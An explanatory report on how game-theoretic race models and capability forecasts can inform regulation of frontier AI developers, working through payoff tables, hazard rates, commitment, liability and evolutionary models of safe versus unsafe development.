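# Game theory and capability forecasts as guides to regulating frontier AI developers

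## What regulators want to know, and the basic tools

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Governments have begun to write rules for them. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and in September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Regulators who draft such rules have to guess whether developers will comply, slow down, move work elsewhere, or hurry to finish before a rule starts. They also have to guess how the rule will affect competition, since a cost or delay for one company may help its rivals. And because a rule can take years to write and stays in force for longer, they need some idea of how capable the models will be when it applies.

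Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, covers developers' responses and competition. Capability forecasts cover timing. Both rely on a few basic ideas, most of which are older than AI.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values the outcome of everyone's choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

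Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, build a game of this kind that is small enough to work through by hand. Their players are two countries, but the game also fits two developers. Each chooses to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will do. The first to reach the prize gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A careful developer facing a fast one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either goes fast, both lose c, which stands for the added danger.

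For example, let A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1. Two careful developers each expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one goes fast, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, and its careful rival expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 3. Two fast developers each expect 6 − 1 = 5. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the developer whose choices label the rows.

| c = 1 | Rival careful | Rival fast |
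|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 7 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. Going fast is therefore best whatever the rival does. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both developers to go fast, although both would be better off if both were careful.

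Now let the shared cost rise to c = 3 and leave everything else alone.

| c = 3 | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Fast** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If its rival is careful, a developer now prefers to be careful too, because its payoff is 6 rather than 5. If the rival goes fast, going fast is still better, because the damage is done either way and speed improves the odds of winning the prize. The game is now a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both go fast. The change happens where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from outpacing a careful rival, which is 2 with these numbers.

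The two games need different rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful does little because each developer does better by breaking it, and publishing each developer's speed only shows its rival when there is an advantage to take. A rule has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 for going fast makes careful the best choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 1.5 only turns the first table into a coordination game, in which both developers may still go fast.

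In the second table, each developer will be careful without the threat of a fine if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 6p + (1 − p) and going fast is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), so being careful is better only when p exceeds two thirds. Inspections and disclosure, or a common rule (one limit on development that binds every developer in the market), can raise p above two thirds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety, and they correspond closely to the tables. High trust corresponds to a high p, and the other four conditions concern the payoffs in the cells: large gains when both cooperate, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains from exploiting a cooperative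 rival, and large shared losses when nobody cooperates.

Writers disagree about which game frontier developers are in. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, wrote in September 2026 that the leading companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not exploit it. But if assurance would be enough, he is describing the coordination game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race in general is a coordination game. If the rival pauses, building alone brings a win worth W with probability 1 − q and a disaster of size D with probability q, while pausing brings zero. Pausing is therefore better once q exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. A commenter objected that some decision-makers might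 value a win as much as they fear the disaster, or more, which would raise the threshold to 50% or higher. No measurement settles the ratio of W to D.

A less hopeful possibility is what game theorists call deadlock, in which both players prefer that both be unsafe. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock within a single round, because two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players earn 59 each, while two unsafe players earn 68 each, multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out the gains. Both players do better by being safe once the chance of losing the gains exceeds about 13%. Below that level, they have no shared interest in slowing down, and the case for a rule has to rest on harm to other people.

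The analysis so far assumes that developers make this choice only once. Abraham and colleagues note that when a dilemma repeats with no known last round, the threat of retaliation can keep patient players careful. They also list what their game leaves out, including private information, more than two players, and the possibility that coming second is an advantage.

### Hazard, externality, discounting and commitment

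In the tables, a single number, c, represents the danger. In many race models (games in which developers choose between speed and safety while competing to be first or furthest ahead), danger instead builds up over time. These models use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Hazard functions*, Breheny's lecture notes on survival statistics, gives the standard definitions. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of getting through the period without a disaster is e^(−H), so the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H).

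If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also uses this example. The probability is below 12% because a disaster in March rules out one in April. Multiplying twelve monthly survival chances of 0.99 gives nearly the same answer, and the product approaches e^(−0.12) as the months are divided into shorter steps. H and the probability of disaster differ little over one year, but over ten years at the same rate H reaches 1.2, which cannot be a probability, while the chance of disaster is about 70%.

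An externality is an effect of a decision on people outside it that the price does not reflect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians who never bought it. Gan applies the idea to how fast developers move, using "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stood to gain. If there are three equal developers, each counts only its own third of that loss when deciding how fast to go. Even if the three decided together, they would still not count the losses of people outside the industry.

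*Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) describes economists' two classic remedies for harm that falls on others. Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm. Ronald Coase argued that the parties could negotiate a solution, but this requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. Frontier AI falls far short of the last condition, because developers know more about their unreleased models than anyone else does. A tax is also hard to set, because someone has to estimate the cost of the harm before it happens.

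Discounting means giving less weight to a payoff the later it comes. As of February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to appraise public projects, set the rate for short-term proposals at 3.5% a year after inflation. At that rate, £100 in ten years counts as about £71 today. Discounting gives a developer a reason to hurry even without a rival, since an earlier prize is worth more. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) multiply each future profit by both a discount factor and the chance that no disaster has happened by then. The weight on a profit at time t is e^(−rt − H), where r is the discount rate and H is the hazard accumulated up to t. Hazard therefore works like an addition to the discount rate, although a developer can lower the hazard by going slower.

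A commitment binds a party in advance so that others can rely on what it will do. The Nobel Prize press release on the economist Thomas Schelling credits him with showing that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options. Suppose one developer posts a bond of 3 that it forfeits if it goes fast. In either table, careful is now its best choice, and its rival knows it. In the coordination game, the rival is then careful too, and both get 6. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival goes fast and gets 7, while the committed developer gets 3, less than the 5 it would have had in an open race. One company's pledge can therefore slow its rival or just leave the company behind, depending on payoffs that outsiders cannot see. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms sometimes, but not always, gain from credible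 commitments to slower development.

### What a capability forecast is

Capability forecasts are predictions of what AI models will be able to do by a given date. Forecasters make them in three main ways.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. If some measure of capability has doubled every six months, the method predicts four more doublings over the next two years, a sixteenfold rise. Small errors in the estimated rate quickly become large errors in the forecast. If the true doubling time is eight months, the rise over two years is only eightfold, and a rule timed to take effect at the sixteenfold level starts eight months too early. The method also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue.

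In an expert survey, researchers ask experts for dates or probabilities and usually report the median answer. Experts can consider factors that no data series contains, but their answers depend on how the question defines the capability. The spread between their answers does not measure how uncertain each expert is.

A scenario is a detailed, hypothetical course of events with dates and numbers. In one published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, three companies take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they go at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Those figures are judgments about what would happen if the scenario's assumptions held, so a reader still needs to judge how likely the assumptions are.

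Careful forecasters give an interval as well as a central guess. An 80% interval of 2028 to 2034 means the forecaster puts an 80% chance on the event falling within those years. One outcome can hardly prove such a claim wrong, but over many forecasts, about eight in ten of a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the actual outcome. An interval from a fitted trend line is often too narrow for a regulator's purposes, because it reflects the scatter of past points around the line but not the chance that the trend will change.

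For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters who believe 70% get the best expected score by stating 70% rather than exaggerating. For intervals, a common score adds the width to a penalty for missing, which for an 80% interval is ten times the size of the miss. A four-year interval that misses by two years therefore scores 24, while a ten-year interval that contains the outcome scores 10. Both kinds of score can be calculated only after the forecast date has passed, so they are of limited help to a regulator who must write a rule before then.

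### Theorems, fitted models and estimates

Numbers and conclusions about AI races come from three kinds of work, which fail in different ways.

A theorem follows from its assumptions by logic alone, so new data cannot refute it, though data could show that the assumptions fit the industry badly. One small theorem is that fast beats careful, whatever the rival does, when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar but much larger theorem for two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the hazard is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and pacing (deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up) is not. When the hazard is high, the reverse holds, and in between both are equilibria. The theorem does not establish which of these three ranges the real hazard lies in.

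Fitting a model means setting its parameters so that it reproduces chosen target numbers. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario and assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research. He then sets the strength of competition in the model to whatever value produces that half. Because the half is an input, the model is not evidence that developers race that hard. The model can show how much slower the same developers would go under a common rule, for example, but that comparison depends on the targets. Gan marks each input as a target, an assumption or a fitted value, and states that the numbers are not estimates of any developer's capabilities or of catastrophe risk.

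An estimate from data starts from observations, and more or better observations can reduce its error. Breheny plots the hazard of dying at each age from American death counts for 1960, and warns that the curve is somewhat biased because he did not adjust for changes in population size. Nobody can draw such a curve for AI catastrophes because there is no record of past ones, so every catastrophe hazard in a race model, however precisely stated, is an assumption or a fitted value. An expert survey is also an estimate, but of what experts believe. Surveying ten times as many experts would measure the median opinion more precisely, but might not bring it any closer to the date when the capability arrives.

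## How rivalry cuts into safety: static race models

In the two tables above, a developer could only be careful or fast. Static race models keep the single, simultaneous decision but let each developer choose how much safety to give up. They can show how the danger changes with the size of the lead, the number of rivals, and what the rivals know about each other.

Several later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016.

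### How much safety a leader can afford

Each of n teams has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team does not care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

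Enmity between companies can reflect economic interests rather than dislike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses this set-up, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first brings only a modest advantage, or because a disaster would hurt the wider economy.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its payoff from overtaking is then just under s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. Its payoff from staying behind is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to a loser. Overtaking is better when

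s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore loses the race if it sets its safety level above Δ/e. Going below Δ/e would only endanger its own prize, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, a leader that chooses a safety level of 0.6 can be overtaken by a rival that chooses just under 0.4. The rival's expected payoff is then just under 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it stays behind. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival gets 0.2 either way and gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Both results agree with the formula in the paper. The leader is completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as e.

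In this model, a close rival makes the winner dangerous, however capable the winner is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar result for two countries that choose only between safety and racing. When the two are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome. When the gap is wide enough and the risk high enough, the front-runner loses nothing by choosing safety, and racing is self-destructive for the laggard. The model also allows for ruin being worse than losing to the rival, and for some parameter values both countries then choose safety.

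### When more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues calculate an overall risk by assuming that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is low, a team can make up for any lack of skill by cutting corners, but when µ is high, skill mostly decides the race. They then solve the model for three levels of knowledge.

In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. The paper compares this to AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Suppose all teams choose the same s and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. The gain and the loss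 balance when s = µ/(en).

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. In the third, the public case above, the leader's safety level is Δ/e. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Chance of disaster, two teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
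| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, as it always is in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The ranking of the other two conditions differs between the rows. When teams know only their own capability, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. Both situations become rarer as µ rises, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster, so private knowledge is safer than public knowledge when µ is high. Public knowledge is safer when both skill and enmity matter little.

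Taken literally, this result would count against publishing how capable each developer's models are, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) replaces that assumption with a two-player model in which a higher score only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When capabilities are published, players who find that they are close cut safety, while players who find that they are far apart compete less. The first effect is larger in very decisive races, as in the original model. As luck comes to matter more, the second becomes larger, and public information becomes safer than private information.

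Emery and colleagues argue that luck matters a lot in real technology races because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. That seems right, but nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in frontier AI is. There is also an argument against secrecy when firms can react to each other over time. According to Gan's summary of Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. All of these results concern information about capability. Rules that make developers show how careful they are being address a different problem, the fear of being exploited, which drove the coordination game in the previous section.

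### Whether more competitors mean more danger

Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always raises the risk, both when no team knows any capability, even its own, and when every team knows all of them. In the second case, adding teams to the same range of capabilities shrinks the average gap between first and second to µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so the leader must give up more safety to stay ahead.

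When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can instead lower the risk. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak. The chance rises to 3.8% with ten teams, because each team needs a much higher capability before it feels able to be fully safe.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets the opposite result from a different static model. Each of N players chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but somewhere there is an unknown limit, and if any player goes past it, everyone loses 1. If nobody does, the winner gets a prize worth π. A parameter α sets how strongly the contest favours the player with the loosest restrictions. When risk rises in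 proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N)/(απ)]).

Let π be 0.1, so that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and let α be 30, which makes the contest very decisive. For two players, the first bracket is 4 and the second is 1.05/3 = 0.35, so the chance of catastrophe is 1/2.4, or about 42%. The table compares this with the public case of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ and e both equal to 1.

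| Competitors | Armstrong and colleagues, public case | Polborn, π = 0.1, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |
| 10 | 91% | 21% |

The two columns can be compared on the direction of the effects but not on their levels, because the parameters mean different things. When there are many players, a small increase in one player's recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, so that player gains less from it. The harm to that player stays the same, because a catastrophe is just as fatal to it however many others die. With ordinary pollution, by contrast, each polluter bears a smaller share of the damage as the number of polluters grows. Polborn's result holds as long as the value of the prize is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe (π of 1 or less).

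The formula also describes the best available outcome. It is always an equilibrium too if every player goes to the limit, because a player who holds back alone lowers their chance of winning without making anyone safer. For the same reason, the player who most wants to win determines how much restraint is possible, and the others match that level.

In both models, a lone developer gains nothing by cutting safety because it has no race to win. The models differ on whether going from five developers to three helps, which is closer to the choice regulators face.

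### One pool of resources for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reaches a different answer from Polborn's earlier work on the question. It models firms competing to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival.

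If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed. This raises the "conditional doom risk", the chance of catastrophe given that some firm reaches AGI. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint used up no resources and the least restrained player determined the danger for everyone. In the newer model, firms have budgets, and competition changes how they spend them. The number of firms has opposite effects in the two models, though one economist worked on both, so the result evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

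The 2026 model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that size, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe just the same, so it may as well try to win.

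The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than their model. Suppose being first without a disaster is worth 10 to a firm, a rival's safe success is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −20 to every firm, whoever causes it. If the chance of disaster is q, the expected value of being first is 10(1 − q) − 20q, or 10 − 30q, which is negative once q is above one third. At q = 0.4 it is −2, so a firm with no rivals would choose not to build AGI and get 0. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that loses the race expects −20 × 0.4 = −8, which is 6 worse than winning. Since more firms mean a higher q, the critical market size in this example is the number of firms at which q passes one third.

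The harm from the disaster, 20q, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison between winning and losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its account of the AGI race on this cancellation. The terms cancel only if the firm's own decision has little effect on q, which isn't the case if its withdrawal would make the other firms much safer or if it is the main source of the danger.

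Above the critical size, every firm in the example would be better off if a common rule stopped them all, because zero is better than −2 or −8. In the account by UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that industry appeals for regulation need not show public spirit, because common constraints reduce the pressure on each firm to give up safety to keep pace. A regulator can therefore infer little about a developer's motives from its support for a rule, but the same incentive means that the support can be sincere.

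### Mergers, resource limits, commitments and a public project

Mergers are the most direct way to reduce fragmentation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, except in very specific situations. Under Polborn's 2025 formula, however, a merger that reduces three competitors to two raises the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 42%. Antitrust law also limits how far a government can promote mergers.

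In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional doom risk changes sign at the critical market size. As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm spends six units on speed and four on safety, then gains five more units. It might spend eight on speed and seven on safety in a concentrated market, which would make it both faster and safer, but twelve on speed and three on safety in a fragmented one. A limit on computing power therefore delays AGI in both markets, but in the concentrated market it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

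To use this result, a regulator must know which side of the critical size the industry is on. The regulator can't tell this from how much the firms invest, because they race on both sides. Dziuda suggests combining the two policies by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for safety as well as capability. AGI would still arrive sooner. Whether the lower risk justifies this depends on what society could do with the extra time if AGI came later, such as safety research outside the companies.

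Commitments can help because rivals respond to them. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out such a commitment, but their public case with two teams can be used to calculate its effects. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety 0.2 in equilibrium, so the chance of disaster is 80%, the leader's payoff is 0.2 and its rival's is 0.1. If the leader instead binds itself to complete safety, the rival overtakes it with a safety level of just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to about 10%. The rival gets about 0.9, and the leader, which values the rival's success at one half, gets about 0.45. Both gain, although the leader has given up the race. If enmity is 1, however, the leader gets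 nothing from its rival's success and will not make the commitment.

Lowering enmity therefore makes commitment easier, and it also raises the level of safety a leader can maintain without a commitment. One way to make losing less bad is a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest shared technology, joint projects and agreement on common aims.

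The remaining option is a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed. In the 2026 model, such a project can offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris writes that Switzerland is now advancing a similar approach. The benefit depends on whose AI can cause a disaster. If only the winner's can, a careful project helps whenever it wins. In Polborn's 2025 model, the least careful player determines the danger, so a careful newcomer doesn't reduce it directly and can help only by changing what the others do.

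### One-off choices, a single winner, and safety that costs speed

Most of these results come from models in which firms decide once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers watch each other, and a pause or a release can be temporary. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) relaxes the one-decision assumption a little by modelling two firms over two periods. Each firm can deploy its product early and withdraw it if it proves unsafe, or delay deployment to test it. Deploying early gains a firm a larger market share. The two products are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe, because developers use similar methods.

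Rivalry can cause a race to the bottom, in which both firms deploy before they should. It can also cause too little early deployment. When testing is weak and the products are very similar, each firm prefers to let the other try first and learn from the result, so fewer firms deploy early than would be best for the two together. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the typical result moves from a race to the bottom to too little early deployment, and finally to both firms staying out because of the risk, with or without competition. A model with a single decision and irreversible disasters cannot produce too little early deployment, because that result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does irreparable damage. People who fear loss of control over AI doubt that this would be possible.

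The assumption of a single winner has two parts, and relaxing them changes the risk in opposite directions. One part is that the winner takes the whole prize. If strong contenders share the market, a small lead is worth less, so developers have less reason to cut corners for it. In Polborn's formula, lowering α from 30 to 3 with two players reduces the chance of catastrophe from 42% to under 7%. Several frontier developers sell competing models today, which suggests that α is fairly low. It could rise if better internal models let a company build the next generation faster, which Choi and colleagues describe as one source of first-mover advantage.

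Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's safety matters too, and the danger grows the more it matters. One reason is that losers tend to be weaker developers, which cut more corners. Another is that each developer relies on the other's precautions, since it bears only part of the consequences of neglecting its own. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption looks too optimistic for AI systems that could do harm even if their developer loses the race, which probably include any that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

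The last shared assumption is that safety work slows development. Delaying a release for tests surely does, but other safety work makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which a developer would want anyway. Emery and colleagues mention a model by Stafford and co-authors in which investments in safety and research progress complement each other. In that model, a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The rule that a comfortable lead makes a developer safer therefore does not carry over to this model either.

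### Whether customers and liability reward safety

A common objection to race models is that unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits, so competition should push developers towards safety. Armstrong and colleagues do not include the loss of customers in their public case, but it is easy to add. Suppose that customers' preference for safe products offsets a fraction b of the score a team loses through safety, so that its score is c − (1 − b)s. To overtake, a rival must now cut its safety by more than Δ/(1 − b), and the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/[(1 − b)e].

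With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, setting b to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. At b = 0.6, the leader is completely safe. Customers can therefore make a large difference without paying the full cost of safety, so the objection is a strong one.

But it applies only to safety that customers can see and want. A business notices when a model makes mistakes in its accounts, but it has little way of telling whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers. The value of b may be close to zero for dangers of that kind.

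Liability could fill the gap by charging developers for harm to others. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that private and social incentives agree only when the ratio of harm the firm does not pay for to harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumer benefit to the firm's profit. Suppose a safe product brings the firm 10 and consumers 30, and an unsafe one does 400 of harm. Consumers gain three times as much as the firm, so to align the incentives the firm should pay for 100 of the harm and leave 300 uncovered. It then bears a quarter of the harm and receives a quarter of the benefit, and both the firm and society want immediate deployment only if the probability of harm is below about 9%. If the firm has only 50 to lose before it goes bankrupt, it will deploy at any probability up to about 17%.

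Even well-designed liability may not stop a firm from deploying too early when it has a rival. Suppose early deployment costs a firm 2 on average, after liability, but raises its share of a later market worth 20 from 50% to 70%, provided both products turn out to be safe. If there is an 80% chance that they do, the extra share is worth 0.2 × 20 × 0.8 = 3.2, which is more than 2, so the firm deploys early. Its rival makes the same calculation, and each ends up with half the market, as if both had waited, but 2 worse off. Choi and colleagues conclude that a government would also have to reduce first-mover advantages or the similarity between products. Where it cannot, they see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU AI Act.

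*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar view of liability by looking at how AI companies are financed. A start-up that falls behind its competitors can lose its investors, and for many start-ups that threat is more immediate than a rare liability claim. The paper proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks. Insurers do not have to choose between safety and other research, and they could refuse to cover a developer whose precautions fall below a minimum. But they would find it hard to set premiums without a record of past AI catastrophes.

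## How the length of the race matters: the evolutionary model

In the models so far, each developer calculates its own best choice, usually once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead model developers who race over many rounds and copy whoever is doing well. This method, evolutionary game theory, began in biology, where a strategy spreads because the animals that use it leave more offspring. Their paper, *To regulate or not*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, concludes that the right rule depends on whether the prize is near or far off.

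### Rounds, prizes and copying

Two developers, drawn from a population of 100, enter a race that takes W rounds of safe work. A developer that works safely pays c per round and moves at speed 1. One that works unsafely avoids that cost and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. (In Armstrong and colleagues' model, s stood for the safety level instead.) Each round, the two developers share market earnings of b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins the prize B, or they split it if they finish together.

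A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The model also includes a simple form of regulation, in which a developer working unsafely has a fixed probability of being caught in each round and, if caught, earns nothing in that round.

Some developers always work safely, some never do, and conditionally safe developers start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. From time to time, a developer compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. With the paper's β of 0.1, a developer that compares itself with one earning 20 more switches about 88% of the time. Very rarely, a developer tries a strategy at random. Through copying,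 that strategy then either disappears or spreads to everyone, so the whole population uses a single strategy almost all the time.

### Three zones in a short race

In this model, a race is short when the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than a round's ordinary income. In the main example, the prize B is 10,000, the number of rounds W is 100 and b is 4, so the prize is worth 100 per round and b and c hardly matter. Leaving out b and c gives these average payoffs per round.

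| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Payoff per round | With s = 1.5 and p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W | 50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p)sB/W | 60 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p)sB/2W | 30 |

The factor s appears because an unsafe race ends sooner, which spreads the same prize over fewer rounds.

Developers as a group do better when all are safe if B/2W is greater than (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to

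p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads by copying is a separate matter. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half the developers use each. With B/W as the unit, a safe developer's two possible payoffs add up to 1/2 and an unsafe developer's to (1 − p)(s + s/2). Safety therefore spreads when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers are better off if all of them are unsafe, and copying leads them to that outcome. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and regard a rule that enforces safety there as over-regulation. Above 78%, safe work spreads without any rule. The dilemma zone lies between the two thresholds. At a risk of 60%, safe developers in an evenly split population average 25 and unsafe ones 45, so unsafe work takes over and everyone ends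 up with 30 instead of the 50 they would get if all were safe. At 80%, safe developers average 25 and unsafe ones 22.5, so safe work spreads.

Simulations agree with the formulas. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reports in its first version that with p at 75%, the population followed the always-unsafe strategy 81% of the time, and that with p at 90%, it was never unsafe.

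The dilemma zone contains both of the games from the start of this report. With s at 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67%, which is 1 − 1/(2s). Between 67% and 78% it is a coordination game, because an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns less than 50. Developers that calculate their payoffs could stay safe in this range if they trusted each other, but developers that copy others tend not to, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one earns nothing, which makes others less likely to copy it.

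Both thresholds rise with the speed advantage, and the upper one also rises with the number of developers in each race. For N developers, the 3 in the formula becomes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

| Speed of unsafe work | All safe is better above | Safety spreads above, two developers | Safety spreads above, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
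| 3 | 67% | 89% | 97% |

With five developers, almost no level of risk is high enough to make safety spread unaided, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. The model therefore implies that more competitors mean more danger, a disputed point on which it agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' public case and disagrees with Polborn's earlier model.

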